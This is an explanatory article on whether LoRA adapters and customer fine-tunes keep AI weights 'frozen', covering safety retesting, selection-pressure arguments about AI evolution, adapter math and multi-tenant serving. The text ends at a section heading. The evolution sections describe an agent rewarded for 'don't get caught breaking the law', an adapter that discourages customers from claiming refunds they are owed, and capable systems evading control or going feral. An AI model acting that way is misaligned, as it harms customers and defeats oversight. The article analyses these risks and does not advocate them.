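# Do adapters and customer fine-tunes count as keeping AI weights frozen?

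## What it means to keep an AI model's weights frozen

The weights of an AI model are the learned numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A large language model, the kind of system that runs a chatbot, has billions of them. Training sets their values. A program feeds the model an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Developers usually stop changing the weights once they deploy the model, or put it into use, and engineers then call the weights frozen. Conversations with the model don't change frozen weights. A chatbot can refer back to an earlier message only because the software feeds the text of the conversation in again with each new message.

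Many businesses want something more specific than a general chatbot, and this is where the word gets slippery. Take an invented case, an online furniture shop that wants a model to answer its customers' emails. The shop cannot afford to train a model from nothing, so it goes to a provider that sells access to a base model: a shared, already trained model from which developers make customised versions. The base model produces fluent English and plausible remarks about sofas, but its training data did not include the shop's returns policy. The shop therefore sends the provider 5,000 old customer emails with the replies its best staff wrote, and the provider trains the model a little further on those. This is fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller, narrower set of examples or rewards. (A reward is a score. Instead of sample replies, the shop could supply a record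 of whether each customer had to write a second time, and training would then push the weights towards replies that settle the matter at once.)

Full fine-tuning may change every weight, and it would leave the shop with a complete model of its own to store and run. An adapter is cheaper. It is a small set of extra trained weights that the provider uses together with the base model, whose own weights stay unchanged. When an email for the furniture shop arrives, the provider's computers combine the base with the furniture adapter; when the next message is for a bank, the same base runs with the bank's adapter. Each combination is a variant, meaning any model in use that behaves differently from its base because of an adapter, a fine-tune or a merge. (Merging combines the weights of several fine-tuned models into one without further training.)

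If the provider retrains the furniture adapter every night on that day's emails, it is doing continual learning, which means changing a model's weights from new experience while the model is in use. The provider can still truthfully say that its base model is frozen, but the shop's customers are writing to a system that changed the night before.

### Tests and the model they apply to

Safety testing is one reason to keep weights frozen. Before the launch, the provider might send the support model 2,000 awkward emails. One customer asks whether the fumes from a new wardrobe are dangerous for a baby, and another tries to get a different buyer's home address. Staff read the replies and decide whether the model is fit for use. Their results apply to the weights they tested, so if the provider then changes those weights, the results describe a model that is no longer in use.

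Earlier test results may still be a decent guide after a small change to the weights, because such a change can leave most behaviour as it was. Experiments are needed to show how often it does. But an engineer cannot tell from the altered numbers which of the 2,000 replies would now be different, so the only reliable way to find out is to run the test again. A model that keeps learning in use needs retesting after every update.

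### Fewer variants, less for selection to act on

The other reason comes from evolutionary biology. In 1970, the geneticist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection in a population. Individuals must differ in their characteristics (variation), offspring must resemble their parents in whatever affects their success (inheritance), and individuals with some characteristics must survive and reproduce at higher rates than individuals with others (differential success). None of these conditions requires DNA, so in principle they can hold for languages, business methods or software.

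Dan Hendrycks (2023) argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI development meets all three conditions for natural selection. For variation, he expects many AI systems rather than one, partly because individuals and companies have reasons to fine-tune a generic model for their own needs. Inheritance, which he calls retention, only requires each generation of models to resemble the one before. This happens whenever developers copy a model, modify it, imitate it, or reuse its architecture and data to train a new one from scratch. Differential success occurs because people adopt and copy some systems more than others. Hendrycks adds that a system can spread by being useful or by merely appearing useful.

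He also cites a theorem of the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher, which ties the speed of adaptation to the amount of variation. The simplest version, with perfect copying, takes a few lines. Let type $i$ make up a share $x_i$ of the population and leave $f_i$ copies of itself in the next round. Average success is $\bar f = \sum x_i f_i$. After one round type $i$ has the share $x_i f_i / \bar f$, so the new average is $\sum x_i f_i^2 / \bar f$, and the gain is

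$$\Delta \bar f = \frac{\sum x_i f_i^2 - \bar f^2}{\bar f} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{\bar f}.$$

Suppose half of all furniture shops use support model A and half use B. Each shop with A leads to one shop using A next year, and each shop with B leads to three using B. The average is 2 and the variance is 1. A year later, B has three quarters of the market and the average has risen to 2.5. The gain of one half equals the variance divided by the average, as the formula gives. If every shop had used the same model, the variance would have been zero and selection could not have changed the average.

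The relevant quantity in this calculation is the spread in success, so counting variants can mislead. A thousand adapters that differ only in how they greet the customer add almost nothing to that spread. Sorting also uses up variation. Once B has the whole market, change stops until somebody introduces a new variant, so the rate at which new variants arrive matters at least as much as how many exist today.

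None of this shows that the winners will be harmful. To show that, Hendrycks needs the further claim that selection tends to favour selfish systems, meaning those that spread their own information at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. His example is a company that relaxes an AI agent's rule from "don't break the law" to "don't get caught breaking the law". The agent with the looser rule has more options, so it will do better when undetected law-breaking is advantageous, and rivals will feel pressure to copy it. He thinks this could happen quickly because AI generations can be very short, though he allows that extensive coordination could prevent the competition that drives it.

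Hendrycks also says that variation has benefits. Farmers plant different seeds so that one disease cannot destroy the whole field, and a mixed population of AI systems is likewise less exposed to a single shared flaw. Keeping fewer variants to weaken selection means accepting some of that exposure. If the provider's base model has a defect that the adapters do not correct, the furniture shop's model and the bank's model both have it.

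### Breeding and wild evolution

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that Hendrycks's conclusion follows. Using a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, they point out that the conditions are a minimum, and that processes that meet them can be more or less Darwinian. In the textbook cases, variation comes from many small, unplanned changes, and traits pass from parents to offspring along separate branches. In AI development, by contrast, engineers have some idea of what a change will do before they make it, sometimes redesign a system wholesale, and borrow freely from competitors, so traits also pass between branches.

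Boudry and Friederich prefer to compare AI to domesticated animals. Breeders select dogs and cattle ruthlessly, often for docility. On this view, fierce competition among AI companies need not produce aggressive AI, because buyers do the selecting and want obedient products. For example, a furniture shop that drops any adapter that insults its customers is selecting for politeness. Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks that the danger would be grave if superintelligent AI systems went feral, reproducing without human supervision.

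The domestication reply is strong against the idea that competition alone breeds selfishness, but weaker where the buyer selects on a poor measure. Suppose the shop keeps whichever adapter produces the fewest follow-up emails. An adapter whose replies discourage customers from claiming refunds they are owed will score very well, and the shop's managers may not notice for months. Hendrycks's distinction between useful and apparently useful systems covers this case, which can happen without anyone losing control. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how closely people's measures match what they want.

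In *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and people gradually lose control. They argue that selfish replication in ecosystem scenarios reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems.

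Their evidence on that point includes experiments with digital organisms. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, a news summary of the paper, describes one, Tierra, which the ecologist Tom Ray built more than thirty years ago. In Tierra, small self-copying programs competed for memory and processor time. Parasites appeared that relied on neighbouring programs for part of the copying, though nobody had set parasitism as a goal. This is good evidence about programs that copy themselves, but weaker evidence about a furniture adapter, because people at the provider and the shop make the copies.

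The paper's claims about variation and inheritance bear more directly on adapters. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a notice from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, reports the researchers' point that AI systems will be able to inherit acquired traits and improve by design, while living things mostly have to wait for useful random mutations. For example, the shop's Tuesday adapter inherits what training put into the Monday adapter if the provider starts from Monday's weights. *Evolvable AI* recommends that regulators and developers treat model variants as genetic material, and Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter replying to the paper, specify that this includes adapters, fine-tunes and merges.

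Researchers disagree about how borrowing across lineages affects AI evolution. Boudry and Friederich argue that when developers share improvements widely, the family tree becomes tangled and natural selection weakens. According to The Brighter Side of News, Müller and colleagues count adapters and merges among the things that could make AI evolve faster than living organisms, because they let systems keep useful changes and recombine them. The researchers also include language models' ability to borrow and adapt public code, which they compare to one lineage of bacteria taking resistance genes from another. Both views can be right, because borrowing blurs which lineage is winning and also spreads successful traits quickly to many models. For someone worried about a harmful trait spreading among deployed models, the second effect matters more.

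Boudry responded to the PNAS paper in a Quillette essay, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*. He welcomes the paper's distinction between breeders and ecosystems as close to his own, and insists that everything depends on the selection pressures and who controls reproduction. He also wrote a letter to the journal saying that the paper overstates how near the danger is.

In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that breeding can go wrong even when people are fully in charge. Evaluators judge complex AI systems by outward behaviour, as a farmer judges a cow, and such testing is badly suited to finding rare catastrophic failures. Freezing a model's weights keeps its test results relevant but doesn't fix this weakness in the tests. They also see a problem in what developers select for. A cow that gives more milk is no harder to fence in, whereas a more intelligent system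 may be better at evading control. That argument is strongest for general-purpose agents and rather weak for a narrow adapter, such as one that answers questions about sofas.

### Three meanings of "frozen"

The two reasons for freezing weights do not call for the same thing, and "frozen" can describe at least three different arrangements.

1. **Frozen base.** The stored weights of the base model never change.
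2. **Frozen variant.** Each deployed combination of base and add-on stays as it was when somebody tested it.
3. **Closed set of variants.** No new variant enters use unless someone responsible has approved it.

A frozen base is the easiest to verify, because the provider can compare the stored file with a digital fingerprint taken on the first day. A frozen variant keeps a safety test relevant. A closed set limits the supply of new variation and puts a person at the point of reproduction, where Boudry and the PNAS paper agree that control matters. These three tests do not depend on regulators' rules for when a changed model becomes a new one.

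The furniture shop can pass the first test and fail the others within a few months. In March the provider tests the base model with the shop's adapter, and the shop launches it. The provider then starts the nightly retraining, so by April the adapter in use is no longer the one that passed. In May the shop's marketing team uses the provider's self-service page to train two more adapters, one of which it rewards for selling extended warranties. The team tries both on a share of the incoming emails, keeps the one that sells more, and uses it as the starting point for the next pair. Nobody outside the team knows about this. The base model's file remains bit-for-bit identical to the original throughout.

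Lewontin's conditions also hold in this small population because the adapters differ, the marketing team copies the one that sells better, and each new adapter starts from a previous one. The frozen base adds to the inheritance, since every variant carries the same billions of weights. But it limits the differences between variants to what an adapter can store, which depends on the adapter's size and how the provider trains it.

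A system can also fail the frozen base test and pass the other two. This would happen if the provider replaced its base model twice a year, trained a new adapter for each customer, tested every combination, had a named manager sign it off, and then changed nothing until the next replacement.

All three tests concern weights, but changes can persist elsewhere too. Rana and Singh also list prompts, memories, tools and code among the things that one version of an AI agent can pass on to the next. If the shop rewrites the standing instructions that its software places before every email, the support model's replies may change considerably even though every weight in the base and the adapter stays the same.

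## How an adapter alters a model while its base stays the same

The furniture shop's adapter would most likely use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the most common adapter method, which a group at Microsoft devised to reduce the storage needed for many customised models. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of GPT-3, a language model whose 175 billion weights fill 350 GB. A hundred fully fine-tuned copies would fill 35 TB, but one shared base with a hundred 35 MB LoRA adapters would fill about 354 GB.

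### The formula

Most of a language model's weights sit in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The model turns text into lists of numbers, multiplies each list by one matrix after another with some simple operations in between, and ends with a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Models in the Llama family, which Meta publishes, have seven large matrices in each layer. The version with 70 billion weights has 80 layers, so it has 560 of these matrices. LoRA can alter any of them by adding the product of two much smaller ones:

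$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

- $W$ is one weight matrix of the base model. If it turns a list of $d_{in}$ numbers into a list of $d_{out}$ numbers, it has $d_{out}$ rows and $d_{in}$ columns.
- $A$ has $r$ rows and $d_{in}$ columns. It condenses the input into $r$ numbers.
- $B$ has $d_{out}$ rows and $r$ columns. It expands those $r$ numbers into a change to the output.
- $r$ is the rank, which an engineer chooses before training. Values from 8 to 128 are common.
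- $\alpha$ is a constant that the engineer also chooses. Together with $r$ it sets how strongly the adapter counts.
- $W'$ is the matrix that the customised model uses in effect.

During training the program runs each example through the model with $W'$ in place of $W$, but adjusts only the numbers in $A$ and $B$. $A$ starts with random numbers and $B$ with zeros, so $BA$ is zero and the customised model initially behaves exactly like the base. The first adjustment changes only $B$, because changing $A$ has no effect while $B$ is zero.

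Dividing by $r$ lets engineers try a different rank without retuning everything else. $BA$ is a sum of $r$ pieces, each one column of $B$ times the matching row of $A$, and the division turns that sum into an average. *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, used $\alpha = 32$ throughout, which gives a factor of 2 at rank 16. Early in training, the curves for different ranks lay so close together that the experimenters suspected a bug.

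### A worked example

Suppose a matrix has two inputs and two outputs, and treat the outputs as scores. The first is for offering a customer a refund and the second is for offering an exchange. (In a real model, scores appear only after the last layer, and many matrices contribute to them.) Let the scaling factor $\alpha/r$ be 1, and take

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad x = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

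The base computes $Wx = (2, 3)$, so the exchange scores higher. The adapter reduces the same input to a single number, $Ax = 0 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot 1 = 1$, and expands it into a change to the scores, $B \cdot 1 = (2, 0)$. Adding this change to the base's output gives $(4, 3)$, so the refund now scores higher, even though $W$ is unchanged.

This adapter has rank 1, so it responds to one feature of the input (the second number) and pushes the output in one direction (a higher refund score). If the input is $(1, 0)$, the adapter contributes nothing and the adapted model gives the base's answer, $(2, 0)$. Testers who used only inputs whose second number is 0 would find no difference between the variant and its base. With the first number held at 1, the adapter changes which output scores higher only when the second number is between 2/3 and 2.

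Rank therefore limits how many features an adapter can respond to and how many directions it can push the output in, but not how far it can push. If training had produced $B = (200, 0)$, the output would have been $(202, 3)$ and the adapter file would have been the same size.

### Attached and merged adapters

In the calculation above the adapter stayed attached, meaning that the computer worked out $Wx$ and $BAx$ separately and added the results. The provider could also add $BA$ to $W$ once and store the sum:

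$$W + BA = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix turns $(1, 1)$ into $(4, 3)$ by itself. The two forms agree for every input, since $(W + BA)x = Wx + BAx$. Engineers say that they have merged the adapter into the base. (This is a different operation from merging several fine-tunes.)

A merged model runs as fast as the base, but every variant needs a full-size set of weights. An attached adapter needs little space but adds some calculation to every step. Merging is reversible, as Hu and colleagues point out, because a computer can subtract $BA$ to recover $W$ and then add another customer's adapter.

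The result of the first test of "frozen" therefore depends on whether the provider merges the furniture adapter into the base weights, even though customers receive the same replies either way. The base weights in the provider's computer memory match the digital fingerprint from the first day if the adapter is kept separate, but not if it is merged.

The equality has one practical exception. To save memory and time, providers increasingly store weights in formats with 8 or even 4 bits per number. These formats allow few distinct values, so the software rounds each weight to the nearest one available. *EpiLoRA* (Tran and Yu, 2026) explains that merging an adapter into such a base changes only those weights whose update exceeds half the gap between neighbouring values. Suppose the available values are 0.5 apart and a weight is 2.0. An update of 0.2 gives 2.2, which rounds back to 2.0, so the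 update is lost. An update of 0.3 gives 2.3, which rounds up to 2.5, a larger change than training produced.

Small fine-tunes are the most vulnerable to this, because most of their updates may fall below the threshold. Serving software avoids the problem by keeping adapters attached and in a finer format. But if a provider tested the furniture adapter attached and then launched it merged into a 4-bit base, it would be launching a model it had not tested.

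### Any fine-tune is a base plus a difference

LoRA keeps the base and the change in separate files, and it is tempting to treat that separation as a safeguard. In fact anyone can separate any fine-tune in the same way. Suppose full fine-tuning has rewritten every number in the example matrix, giving

$$W^* = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 5 \\ 7 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Subtract the original, and the difference is

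$$D = W^* - W = \begin{pmatrix} -2 & 5 \\ 7 & -2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The provider can keep $W$ unchanged, store $D$ beside it, and add their outputs for each input. For the input $(1, 1)$, the base gives $(2, 3)$ and the difference gives $(3, 5)$, which add up to $(5, 8)$, the same output $W^*$ gives. Hu and colleagues likewise describe full fine-tuning as starting from weights $\Phi_0$ and ending at $\Phi_0 + \Delta\Phi$, where $\Delta\Phi$ contains as many numbers as the original model.

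The change an add-on makes need not be small. A provider could take an unrelated model with matrices of the same shape, subtract the base from it, and call the result an add-on. The base file would pass every fingerprint check while the system behaved like the unrelated model. An unchanged base file therefore cannot by itself show that behaviour is frozen, only that any change is stored outside that file.

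LoRA is distinctive because it restricts the change $BA$ to a matrix of rank $r$ or less, which makes the adapter small when $r$ is low. A 4096 by 4096 matrix holds 16,777,216 numbers, and so does the full difference between its original and retrained versions. At rank 16, $A$ and $B$ together hold $(4096 + 4096) \times 16 = 131{,}072$ numbers, or 0.78% as many. The reduction in size shrinks as the rank grows and disappears at rank 2048, where $A$ and $B$ together hold as many numbers as the full matrix. At rank 4096 they hold twice as many and can express any difference. Experiments are needed to determine how close a low rank comes to full retraining.

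The size of an adapter also depends on how many of the model's matrices it covers. Hu and colleagues adapted only the matrices of the attention mechanism, the part of a layer that relates each token to the others. Thinking Machines Lab adapted the rest too. On a Llama model with 8 billion weights, its adapters ranged from about 3 million numbers at rank 1, or about 0.04% of the base, to 700 million at rank 256, or nearly 9%.

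A full-size difference also saves no resources when the model runs. *Scute* (Walker and Baraniuk, 2026), a system for serving many kinds of adapter from one base, excludes full fine-tuning because every customer would need a complete matrix in addition to the shared one. These resource demands push providers towards small adapters, although the arithmetic works for a difference of any size.

### Serving many customers from one base

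A language model writes a reply one token at a time. At each step the graphics processor (GPU) has to read the model's weights from its memory, and one reading can advance many replies at once. Requests that a GPU processes together form a batch. In *Punica*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2023) measured a step at 11 milliseconds for one short request and 13 milliseconds for a batch of 32. Longer requests gained less from batching, with the step time rising from 17 to 34 milliseconds.

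Ordinary batching works only if every request uses the same model. If the provider had merged the furniture adapter into one copy of the base and the bank's adapter into another, it could not batch their messages together. Most of its customers' messages would then run in batches of one or two.

Punica, one of the two systems from 2023 that made shared serving practical, keeps the adapters attached and splits the calculation. Suppose the shop's message and the bank's both reach the example matrix as $(1, 1)$. The GPU multiplies both by $W$ in a single operation and gets $(2, 3)$ for each. It then applies the shop's adapter to the first result, giving $(4, 3)$. If the bank's adapter has $B = (0, 2)$ and $A = (1, 0)$, it adds $(0, 2)$ to the second result, giving $(2, 5)$. The GPU does the large multiplication by $W$ once for the whole batch, and only the small adapter multiplications differ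 between customers.

Each request contains the customer's text and the name of an adapter. Punica's scheduler sends it to the busiest GPU that still has room in its batch, which holds up to 32 requests, so that idle machines can be returned to the cloud provider. If the adapter is not yet in the GPU's memory, the system copies it there while the GPU continues generating the other replies. The copy takes about 2 milliseconds and a generation step takes about 30, so the new request can usually join the batch at the next step. Each request leaves the batch when its reply is finished.

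In tests with a 7-billion-weight Llama model, Punica produced 1,044 tokens per second whether the requests all used the same adapter or each used a different one. vLLM, a widely used serving program, reached 1,140 when it ran the base alone. On the 70-billion-weight model, spread over eight GPUs, vLLM produced only 21 to 25 tokens per second when it had to treat each adapted model as a separate one, while Punica stayed above 440. The adapters in these tests contained random numbers, so the tests did not measure the quality of the replies. The speed results are still valid, because speed depends on the size of an adapter's tables of numbers and not on the values in them.

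*S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023), the other early system, serves more adapters than a GPU can hold. It keeps all of them in the computer's main memory, which is larger and cheaper, and moves only those that the current batch needs onto the GPU. It predicts from the queue which adapters the next batch will use and fetches them early. Running a 7-billion-weight model on one 80 GB GPU, it handled 8.05 requests per second with five adapters and 7.61 with 2,000, a drop of about 5%. Most of the drop came between 100 adapters (7.99) and 1,000 (7.64). Going from 1,000 to 2,000 barely slowed it, because the number of adapters in any one batch had stopped growing and only the number in main memory increased.

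Sheng and colleagues also compared attached and merged adapters directly. Merging was faster with one adapter but slower with more than two, because the GPU sat partly idle each time the system switched from one customer's weights to another's. For the provider, the frozen base is thus a way to fill batches, and any benefit for safety testing is a by-product.

### What happens in commercial services

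Production data show that providers use both forms side by side. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (Jaiswal, Arun et al., 2025) studied one week of traffic in October 2025 at an unnamed company with more than a thousand adapters in use. For one base model in one region, five adapters received over 70% of the requests. Adapters that busy can keep a dedicated server full, so the paper suggests merging each into its own copy of the base. Each of the other adapters received well under 1% of the traffic and had to share servers.

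An adapter could therefore start out attached to the base model, become popular, and then be merged into a copy of it without any retraining. Its owner would notice no change except perhaps faster replies. But an auditor who checked base files would find one more server whose weights no longer matched the original.

Customers who share a server can slow each other down. When Jaiswal and colleagues ran a rank-8 adapter alongside a rank-128 adapter, the 95th-percentile wait for a first token was 84% longer for rank-8 requests than when they ran only with other rank-8 requests. The GPU programs that process several adapters in one batch set the amount of work by the largest rank present, so the large adapter slows requests to the small one. This affects only the timing, and the shop's reply still comes from its own $A$ and $B$, whatever adapter the bank uses.

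Some services also let a single request use several adapters at once. *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (2026) covers a commercial image-generation service where 77.7% of requests used no adapter, 20.7% used one and 1.6% used more than one. Loading an adapter took about 4.4 seconds there, far longer than in Punica's tests. Though few requests combine adapters, those that do bear on the third test, a closed set of variants, because approving each adapter separately does not approve their combinations. A thousand approved adapters can form 499,500 pairs, and a user creates one of those pairs by requesting it.

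### The memory arithmetic

If a base takes up $b$ gigabytes and each adapter takes up $a$, then $N$ customers need $Na + b$ gigabytes in all, against $Nb$ for full copies. Chen, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *InfiniLoRA*, put the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 model at 140 GB and a rank-64 adapter for it at 1.05 GB. Rounding the adapter up to 1.1 GB, a thousand customers need

$$1{,}000 \times 1.1 + 140 = 1{,}240 \text{ GB},$$

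or 1.24 TB. A thousand full copies would need 140 TB, about 113 times as much. Each further customer adds 1.1 GB instead of 140.

The adapters still add up, and from the 128th customer onwards they take up more space than the base. Storing all of them on every server would also be wasteful. Jaiswal and colleagues estimate that 500 adapters of 2 GB each would occupy 1 TB of main memory on each machine. Their system gives each server only the adapters it is likely to need and fetches the rest from other servers.

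Adapters save less storage with newer mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of these models contains many sub-networks, called experts, and the model uses only a few of them for any given token. A LoRA adapter normally has separate small matrices for every expert, so it grows with the number of experts. Chen, Ruan and colleagues list an adapter of 6.18 GB for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 60 GB model with 128 experts per layer. A thousand of those adapters plus the base take up 6.24 TB, against 60 TB for full copies, so the saving falls from a factor of 113 to less than 10.

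Adapters of that size also compete for GPU memory with the data cached for each conversation in progress. In one test, 256 adapters of 1.69 GB shared four pairs of GPUs. When only a small fraction of the adapters fitted in GPU memory, the slowest requests waited hundreds of seconds for their first token, against a target of a quarter of a second. InfiniLoRA addresses this by moving the adapters to a separate server. The machines running the base model send it their intermediate results at each layer and receive the adapters' contributions back. Chen, Ruan and colleagues report that this raised the number of requests the system could handle within its time limits by a factor of 3.05, a figure described as an average in their abstract and as a maximum in their introduction.

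Under that design, the computers that run the base model hold only the base model. An inspector could confirm that no weight on them had changed since the first day and still learn nothing about the thousand variants whose replies they help produce.

Speed is also getting harder to maintain, because the base is becoming faster to run while the adapters are not. Tran and Yu found that, with vLLM's default settings, one rank-64 adapter slowed a single request on an 8-billion-weight model by 16% with the base in a 16-bit format, 26% in an 8-bit format and 43% in a 4-bit format. EpiLoRA reduces the delay by starting the adapter's work before the base's multiplication so that the two overlap. For models of 8 to 9 billion weights on one generation of NVIDIA GPUs, it cut the time per token by 12 to 24% compared with vLLM's fastest configuration. With 32 customers in a batch, the gain was smaller,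 with throughput rising 5 to 9% on seven of the nine combinations of GPU and model tested.

### Other kinds of adapter

Adapters that came before LoRA also left the base unchanged. They were small extra layers between the existing ones, and the GPU had to run them in sequence. In Hu and colleagues' measurements on GPT-2, an older language model, such layers made single short requests 21 to 30% slower. Prompt tuning and prefix tuning don't touch the matrices at all. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026) describes them as training a few lists of numbers that the model processes as if they were additional tokens, either before the customer's text or inside the attention calculation. These lists take up some of the space available for text and add computation to every request.

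Walker and Baraniuk bring together several newer types of adapter. DoRA splits LoRA's change into a size and a direction and learns them separately. OFT rotates the input before it reaches the base matrix. VeRA uses the same two random matrices for all customers and trains only two short lists of numbers per layer for each customer. (IA)³ multiplies some of the model's intermediate results by learned factors.

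(IA)³ is a useful corrective to the idea that few trained numbers mean a simple change. In the refund example, suppose the adapter consists of two factors, 2 for the first score and 0.5 for the second. The base's $(2, 3)$ becomes $(4, 1.5)$ and the refund wins again. Written as a difference from $W$, the change is

$$D = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & -1.5 \end{pmatrix},$$

which has rank 2, the highest possible for a matrix of this size. No rank-1 LoRA adapter could reproduce it, although that adapter would store four numbers and this one stores two.

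Standard releases of the model-serving programs vLLM and SGLang accept only LoRA adapters, so a provider may want to convert other kinds to LoRA. When Walker and Baraniuk converted (IA)³ adapters to rank-64 LoRA, the adapters kept their accuracy on a mathematical reasoning task if the conversion used the customer's own data, but lost it if the conversion used generic text. Converting an adapter can therefore change the variant as well as the file format, and a changed variant would need testing again.

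Their own system avoids conversion by running all these types in one batch. Generating tokens took 5 to 17% more GPU time with a mixture of types than with the same number of LoRA adapters. With 64 to 1,024 (IA)³ and VeRA adapters on one GPU, the system handled at least 1.5 times as many requests as the converted versions allowed.

### Changing a variant without changing its files

The variant can change even if the base file and the customer's adapter file both stay the same. The simplest way is to change the scaling factor. In the refund example, a factor $s$ in front of $BA$ gives the scores $(2 + 2s, 3)$, so the refund wins only if $s$ is above 0.5. An operator who lowered $s$ from 1 to 0.4 would reverse the decision without changing any trained weights.

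Some techniques save time by skipping part of the adapter's calculation. *LoRazor* (2026) found that vLLM slowed down as the number of different adapters in use increased. LoRazor is faster partly because it selectively skips adapter calculations. With 128 adapters on a Llama model of 3 billion weights, it could handle about 126 requests per second before a queue built up. But skipping part of $BAx$ generally changes the result, so test results from the complete adapter may not hold for a trimmed one.

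A third layer of weights between base and adapter creates another way for this to happen. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Pin Once, Swap Light*, propose that the provider train a shared adapter for each field, such as coding or mathematics, on public data. Each customer then trains a very small adapter of rank 1 or 2 on top, using its own private data. The weights in use are

$$W_{\text{final}} = W_{\text{base}} + \gamma \bar{W} + \delta_i,$$

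where $\bar{W}$ is the change that the shared adapter makes, $\delta_i$ is the change made by customer $i$'s own adapter, and $\gamma$ is a strength setting. The shared part stays in GPU memory, or the provider merges it into the base, and only the customer's part moves in and out. In their experiments that part took up 0.85 MB, against 13.61 MB for an ordinary rank-16 adapter. With a slow connection between main memory and the GPU, the smaller files allowed up to 51% more throughput.

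Li, Wang and colleagues keep $\bar{W}$ fixed once they have trained it. They criticise rival methods that update a shared component whenever a new customer's data arrives, because each update silently changes the models of all existing customers. Similarly, if the provider here retrained its shared coding adapter, the model of every customer in that field would change, even though the original base and each customer's own adapter stayed bit-for-bit identical.

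The setting $\gamma$ has a similar effect on a smaller scale. The customer's adapter is trained with the shared part at full strength, but the system can run it with $\gamma$ at 0.6 or 0.8 if that scores better on a few held-out examples. To show that the furniture shop's variant is still the one that passed in March, a fingerprint would have to cover these settings and the shared weights as well as the two files.

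## How much an adapter can learn compared with retraining every weight

A rank-16 adapter has less than 1% as many parameters as the matrices it modifies, so it might learn far less than full fine-tuning. If it learns nearly as much, the provider loses little by leaving the base model unchanged, but the adapted variants can also differ from the base nearly as much as retrained models would.

The September 2025 report *LoRA Without Regret*, by John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab, compared LoRA adapters of rank 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning on Llama 3 models and Alibaba's Qwen3 models. It tested each condition at several learning rates, which set the size of the adjustment that training makes at each step. LoRA worked best at about ten times the learning rate that suited full fine-tuning, so a comparison at one shared rate would have put one method at a disadvantage.

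### Learning from examples

To test learning from written examples, the lab used one dataset of instructions with good responses and another of worked reasoning. It measured log loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to each correct next token. A loss of one bit per token means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of one half.

High-rank adapters and full fine-tuning improved along almost the same curve. Lower-rank adapters followed that curve at first, then kept learning more slowly, with higher ranks staying on the curve longer. Full fine-tuning also takes more computation per step. For a matrix with $N$ rows and columns, one training pass takes about $3N^2$ multiplications, compared with $2N^2 + 6Nr$ for a rank-$r$ adapter, which is slightly more than two thirds as many when $r$ is small.

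Besides low rank, two things made adapters fall behind. One was a large batch, meaning that the program averaged over many examples before each adjustment. On 10,000 reasoning examples, the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning widened as the batch grew, and raising the rank did not help. This may matter little in practice, because both methods did best with small batches.

How much an adapter can learn also depends on where it is placed. Each layer has attention matrices and MLP matrices, which process each token separately and contain most of the weights. A rank-256 adapter on the attention matrices alone, with 250 million weights, did worse than a rank-128 adapter on the MLP matrices alone, with 240 million. Early LoRA users who adapted only attention, as Hu and colleagues did, were therefore getting less from the method than they could have.

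The amount of data an adapter can absorb depends on its number of weights, which grows with its rank. Schulman's report builds on earlier research in which neural networks stored about 2 bits per weight. Language-model training data usually has a loss of around 1 bit per token, so memorising a dataset takes at most about as many bits as it has tokens. If the furniture shop's 5,000 replies average 200 tokens, they contain a million tokens and take at most about a million bits to memorise. A rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-weight model has about 3 million weights, enough for about 6 million bits, so the shop's data should fit several times over.

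This is a rough guide because it counts the capacity needed for perfect memorisation, which is more than the model needs to answer new emails well, and leaves out how quickly training uses that capacity.

In *Practical LoRA Research* (2025), Baseten, a company that runs models for business customers, compared adapters with full fine-tuning. It trained a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model to write clinical notes, using 1,000, 5,000, 10,000 and 30,000 examples. Another language model then marked each note on five pass-or-fail criteria. With 1,000 examples, every adapter rank from 1 to 64 scored about the same as full fine-tuning, although none did well, averaging about 1.7 to 1.8 out of 5. With 30,000 examples, ranks 1 and 4 had begun to lag behind full fine-tuning, while ranks 8 and above still kept up.

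Baseten proposes a rule of thumb that the number of examples an adapter can absorb grows in proportion to its rank. If rank 1 saturates at 5,000 examples, rank 4 should saturate at about 20,000 and rank 8 at about 40,000. Its own loss measurements fit this only loosely, since rank 4 started to level off at around 10,000. Baseten also claims that ranks 16 to 64 suffice for some datasets of 100,000 to over a million examples, but it sells services that depend on adapters and cannot publish the customer data behind this claim. Still, it gives a sensible explanation for the low ranks, which is that clinical notes follow a template, so each new example adds little new information.

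### Reinforcement at rank 1

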